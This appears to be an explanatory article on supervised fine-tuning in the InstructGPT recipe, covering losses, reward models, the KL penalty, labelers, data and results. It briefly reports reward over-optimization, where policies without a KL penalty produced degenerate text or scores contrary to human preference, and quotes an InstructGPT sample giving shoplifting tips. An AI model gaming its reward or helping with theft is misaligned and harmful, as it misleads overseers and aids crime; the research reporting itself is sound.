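# Supervised fine-tuning as the first step of InstructGPT: human demonstrations before reward modeling

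## The three training steps and the work they came from

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI announced in January 2022. OpenAI built it from GPT-3, an older model that had learned to continue text from the internet, by training GPT-3 further on data from contractors. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Then they ranked answers that models had written, and a separate model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the model trained on the contractors' answers learned to write answers that the separate model scored highly.

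The imitation step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It remained in use after InstructGPT, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, still count it as one of the two main ways to adapt a language model after its initial training.

### Why GPT-3 needed more training

GPT-3 is a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a large text collection. Following an instruction is a different task. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, gives an example of the difference. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

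As a prediction this isn't stupid. A web page with one such line on it may well be a list of such lines. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave roughly this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 guesses at the pattern the text would follow on "a random webpage". (Axios' paraphrase has GPT-3 explaining gravity and relativity to the child, which would be a milder failure. The real output explains nothing.)

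*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls the next-token objective "misaligned" for this reason. Users could often get a decent answer from GPT-3 by putting a few worked examples before the request, and the paper doesn't claim that GPT-3 lacked the ability to do what they wanted. OpenAI described the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the original training's compute and data and so could teach few new ones.

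### The loss on demonstrations

A demonstration is a response to a prompt, written by a person, that the model learns to imitate. OpenAI calls the contractors who write demonstrations or rank outputs labelers. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a base model so as to raise the probability it gives to the demonstrations, and the result is an SFT model. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

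$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. Training adjusts the weights to make this number smaller, averaged over all the demonstrations.

Suppose a demonstration has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The probability of the whole response is the product, 0.1, and the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30. The tokens contribute 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so most of the loss comes from the least likely token. If an update raises that token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss drops to about 1.61.

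Each term in the loss conditions on the demonstrator's earlier tokens. When the model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier tokens, so one odd choice can lead it into text unlike anything in the demonstrations, where further errors become more likely. Jiang and colleagues list this among the method's standing weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) add two more in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it raises the probability of every demonstration, including bad ones.

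### The loss on comparisons

The other two steps are a response to those complaints. A reward model (RM) takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. In InstructGPT it is a GPT-3-style network with a new final layer that produces a number where the old one produced token probabilities. Its training data are human preferences. If a labeler preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the loss on that pair is

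$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A lead of 2 for the preferred response lowers the loss to 0.13, and a deficit of 2 raises it to 2.13. The difference in scores represents the log-odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a loss of this form for video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trace it to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 and compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players.

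Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and averaged the loss over those pairs. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. They chose the constant so that the labelers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero.

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning can use it in place of a human judge. InstructGPT uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the weights in limited steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a reward model to human preferences and then training against it.

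A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what labelers have judged, and PPO will happily leave that territory if a high score lies outside it. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the penalized reward as

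$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

with $\pi$ the model in training, $\rho$ the reference and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. They also published what happens without it. A model that they rewarded for positive sentiment, with no penalty, produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Stiennon and colleagues saw a less comical version when they weakened the penalty by degrees: labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference.

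### The three steps in order

The InstructGPT recipe puts these parts together as follows.

1. Labelers write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-3 on them. An SFT model comes out.
2. Labelers rank model responses to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trains on the rankings, and a reward model comes out. It writes no text of its own.
3. About 31,000 customer prompts go in, with no human answers or rankings attached. PPO starts from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations and raises the reward model's score, less the KL penalty. InstructGPT comes out.

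Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, with labelers ranking the newest model's outputs each time. But Ouyang and colleagues report that, in practice, most of the comparisons were between outputs of supervised models. The demonstrations therefore shaped step 2 as well, because the models trained on them produced most of the outputs that labelers ranked.

### Where the design came from

The idea of imitating first and learning from preferences second predates its use on language models. Ibarz and colleagues, a DeepMind and OpenAI team, trained agents on nine Atari games by cloning human play and then fitting a reward model to preferences between short clips. They cloned human play first because an agent that starts out acting at random visits few interesting situations, so the annotator has little basis for preferring one clip over another. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that demand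 a lot of exploration, agents trained on preferences without demonstrations made no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but they made the agent worse in Enduro, where the human expert played rather poorly.

The need for imitation was less obvious for language models, since a base model already writes fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI mostly skipped the supervised stage. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. For summarization, they ran reinforcement learning directly on the pretrained model, using 60,000 human choices among sets of four summaries. They also tried starting from a model fine-tuned on existing human summaries. The two datasets were CNN/Daily Mail news articles and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters.

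| Result in Ziegler and colleagues | TL;DR, raw start | TL;DR, supervised start | CNN/Daily Mail, raw start | CNN/Daily Mail, supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Share of head-to-head comparisons won | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| Average ROUGE (word overlap with a human summary) | 11.2 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 31.6 |

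The model trained without supervised fine-tuning first learned to copy the source text. It was fairly smart about what it copied, skipping greetings and other preamble, and the labelers loved the results. The model that started from supervised fine-tuning paraphrased instead, but much of what it wrote was false because it swapped names and fused sentences that didn't belong together.

There is some reason to doubt the labelers' verdict. They also preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones, 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail, and they liked a baseline that copies the first three sentences even better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed, because they found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned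 copying, and a copied sentence is very quick to check for accuracy.

The accuracy figures are harder to dismiss because the researchers judged accuracy themselves, although 30 articles per dataset is a small sample. The supervised model scored 8 and 19 out of 30 before reinforcement learning, and 11 and 20 after it. Reinforcement learning barely improved accuracy, and the model mostly kept its paraphrasing style. The KL penalty probably contributed, since it holds a model near its reference, presumably the supervised model in these runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the supervised stage used the full set of human summaries, far more than 60,000 examples, and the model that skipped this stage never trained on any of them.

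On its own, this experiment gives little reason to start with demonstrations, but Stiennon and colleagues did so anyway. They first trained GPT-3-style models to predict summaries from a filtered TL;DR dataset of 123,169 posts. They used the resulting supervised model to generate many of the first summaries that labelers compared, to initialize both the reward model and the policy, and as the reference for the KL penalty. The researchers treat this model as the starting point and number only the steps that follow: collecting comparisons, training a reward model, and optimizing the policy with PPO.

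"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also describes more work with the labelers, who received detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat the Reddit posters' own summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

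That result comes from comparing human feedback with the casual summaries Reddit users wrote under their own posts. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline. It therefore remained unclear how well a model trained only on careful demonstrations would have done.

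By 2021 OpenAI was commissioning demonstrations for specific tasks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had labelers write summaries of book passages, fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, and then used comparisons and reinforcement learning. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser. They needed a supervised stage because GPT-3's pretraining had not covered the browser's commands, but they expected imitation alone to go little further than human level. Their best model sampled 64 answers and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time.

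InstructGPT applied the same sequence to nearly any request a customer might type. Summaries were already available on Reddit, but for requests this varied, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write the responses. They credit the method to the two summarization papers of 2019 and 2020. The visible change in the outline is that Step 1 became writing demonstrations and training on them. The work overlapped with the 2021 papers. In January 2021, OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model on its API, the paid service through which customers use its models. That model had learned from demonstrations alone.

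### Earlier names for the stage

Before 2022 the supervised fine-tuning stage had several names. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues mostly write "supervised baseline", which fits its role in their work as the model to beat. Ibarz and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write "behavioral cloning", a term from reinforcement learning research for copying an expert's actions. Nakano and colleagues treat the terms as equivalent, writing "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)". The abbreviation SFT already appeared in the 2020 summarization paper, as a superscript in the KL penalty, where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ denotes the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues still call the product of Step 1 a "supervised policy" in that step's heading, but use "SFT" nearly everywhere else.

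## How the demonstrations were written and the first model trained

Step 1 required people who could write a good answer to nearly anything a customer might type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The same team wrote the demonstrations, ranked model outputs and carried out the main evaluations. None were programmers, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a write-up for Scale AI of a talk by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author.

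### Choosing and instructing the labelers

Candidates first took a screening test. Most of it concerned sensitive content, which Ouyang and colleagues define broadly as anything that could stir up strong negative feelings, political text included. The test had four parts:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and responses, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
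2. Candidates ranked several model outputs for the same customer prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer. The researchers graded each one from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to put together a team with broad coverage.

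The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations, but made the final choice by judgment. Only the writing part tested the skill needed for Step 1, and it used delicate prompts. These turned out to be rare in the SFT training data, where 0.9% of prompts carry a "sensitive content" label, compared with 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts.

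Labelers then went through onboarding and received detailed written instructions, which the researchers kept revising. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and OpenAI also mentions direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to allow this kind of contact. For each prompt, the labeler had to work out what the user wanted, including unstated expectations such as a truthful answer. If the task was very unclear, the labeler skipped it.

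Helping the user sometimes conflicts with being truthful or harmless. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explain this difference by saying that teaching a model to refuse raises design questions they wanted to leave for later, such as how to stop it from refusing innocuous requests. One of their published samples shows the effect. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggests switching bar codes and bribing an employee, among other things.

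### Whose judgment the demonstrations carry

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group of people doing a paid job under particular instructions, rather than with "human values". Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

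The researchers' own preferences also shaped the data. They wrote the instructions, decided edge cases and selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. Customers also shaped the data by supplying many of the prompts. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so the group was weighted toward people in the company's own networks. Labelers couldn't see where a customer planned to use an answer, so they had to guess the intent from the prompt alone.

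Training labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of rankings. A separate group of labelers, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another slightly more often (77%). Rankings make this disagreement measurable, but a demonstration is only one labeler's answer, and the SFT loss treats it as correct.

### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on instructions, but people seldom typed instructions into GPT-3, because it was bad at following them. They set up a pattern for it to continue. One of the paper's mock examples is a numbered list of baby names for a boy, with two names filled in and the third left blank. For the very first SFT model, labelers therefore wrote the prompts as well as the answers. They wrote three kinds:

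- **Plain prompts:** any task the labeler could think of, as long as the collection stayed varied.
- **Few-shot prompts:** an instruction together with several worked examples of it. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with several tweets and the answer "Positive" or "Negative" for each.
- **User-based prompts:** tasks modeled on what people had said they wanted to do when they applied for access to the API. A separate labeler first rewrote the applications as vague, general tasks to protect the applicants' anonymity.

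This training produced the early InstructGPT model that OpenAI put on its API in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts directly to a model. Because the model followed instructions, customers wrote their prompts as instructions, and OpenAI collected these for the later datasets. Every time users switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed them a notice that it might train on their prompts. It left prompts from customers' live products out of the datasets.

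OpenAI also dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 per customer, and removed personal information from the training prompts. Each customer's prompts went into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the test prompts came from customers whose data the model had never trained on. These customers had still chosen to use an early InstructGPT, presumably for tasks it could more or less do.

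### What the 13,000 demonstrations consist of

The paper's roughly 13,000 training prompts are an uneven mixture. The lengths in the table below are in tokens and cover the training and validation sets together.

| Who wrote the prompt | Training prompts | Validation prompts | Median prompt length | Median demonstration length | Mean demonstration length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 11,295 | 1,550 | 324 | 18 | 38 |
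| Customers | 1,430 | 103 | 67 | 39 | 88 |
| Total | 12,725 | 1,653 | | | |

Labelers wrote 89% of the training prompts for Step 1, supervised fine-tuning. This is easy to miss, especially in the conference version, where Ouyang and colleagues describe the overall prompt dataset as mostly customer prompts plus "a small number of labeler-written prompts". That description covers the datasets for all three steps, and labelers wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the combined total.

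The few-shot prompts explain the imbalance. If a labeler wrote the tweet instruction with five tweets and their answers, OpenAI could turn it into five training examples, each with four solved tweets in the prompt and a one-word demonstration for the fifth. The 11,295 figure therefore counts data points. There are fewer distinct instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many. The same construction probably also explains why long prompts full of solved examples are paired with very short answers. A quarter of the demonstrations on labeler-written prompts are nine tokens or fewer.

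Only 11% of the prompts came from customers, but they represent roughly 870 customers, with an average of 1.65 training prompts each. The answers to these prompts were longer, so they make up about 22% of the demonstration text.

Ouyang and colleagues published five labeler-written prompts with their demonstrations, chosen from 15 to show a range of tasks. One prompt contains a definition of serendipity, as events turning out well by chance, followed by the instruction "Use the word in a sentence." The labeler wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity."

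Some of the demonstrations contain errors. In one, the labeler had to find a negative trend in a news article and wrote that weekly jobless claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000, but the article in the prompt gives the starting figure as 866,000. In another, the labeler misspelled Ruth Bader Ginsburg's name.

### Training settings

OpenAI trained SFT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It trained each for 16 epochs, or passes through the training data. The batch size is the number of demonstrations used for each update of the weights, and the learning rate controls how large the update is.

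| Setting | 1.3B and 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rates tried | 7 | 5 |
| Batch size | 32 | 8 |
| Updates in 16 epochs | about 6,360 | 25,450 |

The last row follows from the dataset size: for the largest model, 12,725 × 16 / 8 = 25,450. The true number may be somewhat lower, because Ouyang and colleagues say they filtered out prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, but their length statistics for the SFT data include prompts of up to 2,048 tokens.

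The learning rate started at its peak, with no warmup, and fell along a cosine curve to 10% of the peak. After $t$ of $T$ updates it was

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{peak}}\left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}\right)$$

which comes to 55% of the peak at the halfway point. OpenAI also used residual dropout of 0.2. During training, this randomly zeroes a fifth of the values that each layer adds to the model's running computation, which makes it harder for the model to memorize individual examples.

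### Why OpenAI trained past the lowest validation loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 epochs. They found that training beyond the first epoch improved both the reward model's scores for its outputs and human preference ratings. Validation loss, measured on demonstrations held out of training, got worse after the first epoch, which normally means that the model has begun to memorize and that training should stop. Ouyang and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues had seen similar overfitting in their work on book summaries.

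They offer no explanation and publish no curves, so the size of the effect is unknown. One plausible explanation is that validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words one labeler happened to write. A model can write a good sentence about serendipity while giving almost no probability to the names "Margaret" and "Tom." If further training puts more probability on the wordings the model already favors, and the probability of "Margaret" falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss on that demonstration rises by 2.3, but people reading the model's own sentence would not notice a difference.

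OpenAI picked the final SFT models by their reward-model scores on validation prompts, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The three steps were therefore not strictly sequential, since the reward model from Step 2 was used to choose the final SFT model in Step 1. Because of this selection, the SFT model in the paper's comparisons reflects some preference data as well as the demonstrations. The effect was probably small, because choosing among a handful of trained models is a far weaker use of a reward model than training against it with PPO.

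Later experiments suggest that the overfitting result was not due to chance. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every case, while scores from an AI judge on the trained task held steady or improved through eight. The training examples had to pass the same judge, so its scores are not an independent measure. On IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, however, one model's score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. O'Neill and colleagues also found that validation loss ranked models fairly well when they varied only the learning rate and batch size, so the problem seems to come from using it to compare different amounts of training.

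Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested much more repetition in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using long worked solutions as demonstrations. They trained the open model Olmo3-7B for either 128 epochs on 400 examples or one epoch on 51,200, which is the same number of updates. The model trained on repeated examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on hard mathematics and science questions. Gains leveled off once the model had memorized its training examples, even though validation loss was still rising. Part of the advantage came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which models did 24% of the time after one epoch and 89% after 32. Learning to finish matters less when the typical demonstration is 18 tokens long.

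Some evidence favors fewer epochs. In *EvoLM* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model improved on problems like those in its training data until about eight epochs, but its performance on other kinds of problems peaked at two to four. The most heavily trained versions also gained less from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI started PPO from a separate SFT model trained for only two epochs. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports coding experiments in which the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best by pass@100, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. However, the differences between epochs were tiny, and pass@100 favors models that give varied answers, which a model tends to stop doing as it becomes overconfident. InstructGPT's labelers compared single answers, so their ratings would mostly not have reflected that loss of variety.

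### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the number of operations performed in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. They use the name InstructGPT for the models trained with PPO-ptx, the version of PPO that mixes in updates on GPT-3's original training text.

| Training run, 175B parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
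| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |
| GPT-3's original training | 3,640 | 100% |

The compute figure for SFT is consistent with the number of updates. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so 25,450 updates, each on eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, would take about 5.1 petaflop/s-days. Most of the examples were much shorter than that, so OpenAI probably padded them to full length.

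OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the human feedback for InstructGPT as a whole at about 20,000 hours, or roughly 500 hours for each of 40 labelers.

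## What the SFT model was used for and what the results showed

OpenAI trained two sets of SFT models on the demonstrations. The models trained for 16 epochs served as the baseline in the published comparisons, while PPO started from models trained for only two. Accounts of InstructGPT often treat these as one model, which makes the results look more like a clean comparison of the same model before and after PPO than they are.

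### What Steps 2 and 3 took from Step 1

Supervised models wrote most of the outputs that labelers ranked, so the reward model learned mainly to distinguish good supervised outputs from bad ones. Its training data had fewer examples of the kind of text that a model produces as PPO trains it.

The demonstrations' average score is also the zero of the reward scale, so a score of 1.5 can be roughly interpreted relative to that average. Under the reward model's loss, a labeler should prefer a response scoring 1.5 to one scoring 0 on the same prompt with probability σ(1.5), or about 82%.

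In Step 3, an SFT model was both PPO's starting point and the reference for the KL penalty. A second network, the value function, predicted the expected score so that PPO could make responses that scored higher than predicted more likely. OpenAI initialized this network from the reward model. PPO ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response, so each of the 31,000 or so prompts came up roughly eight times.

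Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to text the reward model can score reliably and also discourages the policy from settling too early on one way of answering.

### The PPO-ptx objective

Ouyang and colleagues combine the reward, the penalty and the updates on pretraining text in one objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

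$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first average is of the penalized reward, taken over customer prompts $x$ and the policy's own responses $y$. The penalty's reference is $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, the supervised model that the policy started from. The second average is over passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training data, and it rewards the policy for still predicting that text well. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. When γ is 0, the objective is plain PPO's.

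Suppose the policy writes a response with a reward of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 20. The penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves 1.1. A log-ratio of 20 means that the response is about 485 million times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. For a response of 100 tokens, this makes each token about 22% more probable on average. A different response with a reward of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 0 would score higher, at 1.2. So the policy gains from moving away from the SFT model only where the reward model's score rises by more than the penalty.

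The pretraining term is expensive. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every PPO episode, about two million in all, which doubled the training time.

### Which models the later steps started from

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for this kind of training, diagrams the InstructGPT recipe as people usually describe it, but the diagram is wrong about InstructGPT in two places. It shows Step 1 producing one SFT model, which is trained on preferences to give the reward model and is also used as PPO's starting point and KL reference. This accurately describes OpenAI's 2020 summarization work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced that work, starting both the reward model and the policy from the SFT model.

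In the appendix to the InstructGPT preprint, Ouyang and colleagues write that the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, mostly reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. This reward model had 6 billion parameters and served policies of all three sizes. The error about its starting point is easy to make because, in the preprint's main text, they describe training the reward model "starting from the SFT model". They chose the other starting point "mostly for historical reasons" and report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model. In the later conference version, they write only that they fine-tuned GPT-3. If plain GPT-3 works as well as a starting point, then the reward model needed the demonstrations for the outputs they led to, and hardly at all for its initial weights.

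The policy did start from an SFT model, but not from the one in the charts.

| | SFT baseline | PPO's starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs on the demonstrations | 16 | 2 |
| Pretraining text mixed in | none reported | 10% |
| Peak learning rate, 175B | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Basis for choosing the final version | reward-model score | low loss on both demonstrations and pretraining text |
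| Use | comparison with PPO | PPO's initial weights and KL reference |

The $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ in the objective is therefore the two-epoch model. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how labelers rated that model on its own, so nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much PPO improved on the model it began with.

### How much the starting point and the penalty mattered

OpenAI compared several starting models for PPO, trained for one or two epochs on the demonstrations with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in. Labelers rated the PPO models from 1 to 7. Ouyang and colleagues write that only the 10% mixture stood out, but also that PPO's performance didn't seem sensitive to the choice of starting model. The differences were probably small.

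The range of epochs tested was also small. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) later tested more epochs and found a clear effect. Its models learned to navigate simulated screens, first through supervised fine-tuning for one to five epochs and then through reinforcement learning. The one-epoch model began reinforcement learning with a lower reward than the others, but it learned faster and finished with the highest reward. The paper's explanation is that a lightly trained model still varies its behavior and so explores more. Screen navigation is very different from answering customers' prompts, but the result gives some reason to doubt that starting from a 16-epoch model would have worked as well in InstructGPT as starting from a two-epoch one.

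The strength of the KL penalty mattered more. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. At β = 2, the response in the example above would lose 40 points for its log-ratio, far more than any plausible gain in reward, so the policy would barely move from the SFT model. At β = 0, the policy could move any distance from the SFT model to raise its reward model score, without a penalty.

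### How labelers compared the models

In the main evaluation, labelers rated each output for prompts from held-out customers from 1 to 7, ranked the outputs for the same prompt, and marked specific faults such as invented facts. OpenAI scored each model by the share of comparisons it won against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, chosen as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the models compared.

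The researchers tested GPT-3 both with and without a prefix of worked examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of them competed to find the best prefix, each spending an hour with GPT-3, and the winner was chosen by the reward model's scores.

The ranking, from worst to best, was GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, SFT and PPO. Adding the pretraining updates made little difference to labelers. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, with 95% confidence intervals:

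- Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time.
- They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the prefix 71 ± 4% of the time.
- InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons against the SFT baseline.

Labelers also preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is the paper's best-known result, and it comes from a model trained with all three steps of the recipe. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

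Two checks make these preferences more convincing. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so OpenAI repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. Labelers who had produced no training data also ranked the models similarly to those who had. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data almost as accurately (69.6%) as those of labelers in it (72.4%).

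### The comparison with FLAN and T0

FLAN and T0 are two large collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with an instruction attached to each task. OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection. It then used the reward model to pick the best version from each run, and both of these had trained on 896,000 examples.

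The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix, but worse than the SFT baseline. The FLAN model won 29.8 ± 2% of comparisons against that baseline, and the T0 model won 26.8 ± 2%. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which seems to understate the gap. Both models did even worse against InstructGPT, which labelers preferred to FLAN 78 ± 4% of the time and to T0 79 ± 4% of the time.

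The comparison between the SFT and FLAN models may be the most useful one in the paper for judging Step 1, because the two share a base model and type of training and differ mainly in their data. Fine-tuning on about 13,000 demonstrations worked better than fine-tuning on about 70 times as many public examples. More public data would probably not have closed the gap, since the FLAN model's reward had leveled off after about 400,000 examples.

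Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, public datasets focus on tasks that a program can grade, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make public datasets as varied as real requests. The SFT model also had another advantage, because the same team wrote its demonstrations and judged the outputs.

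### What changed at each stage on public benchmarks

Labeler preferences cover only the kind of prompts customers sent. OpenAI also ran automatic tests on public benchmarks, and the table compares the results for the 175-billion-parameter models by training stage. Zero-shot prompts contain no solved examples, unlike few-shot prompts. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

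| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, share truthful | 0.284 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.712 |
| TruthfulQA, share truthful and informative | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| SQuADv2 reading comprehension, zero-shot F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot F1 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP reading and arithmetic, zero-shot F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
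| DROP, few-shot F1 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation, zero-shot BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag common sense, zero-shot accuracy | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The SFT model gave truthful answers far more often than GPT-3, but nearly all of the increase came from answers that were true but uninformative. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 0.251 to 0.271 with SFT, then to 0.752 with PPO.

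That jump comes from scores given by models trained to grade the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, for pointing out that these automatic scores overstated PPO's gains. With human graders, the improvement over GPT-3 was "small but significant". The preprint's introduction still states that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the conference version changed this to "more often".

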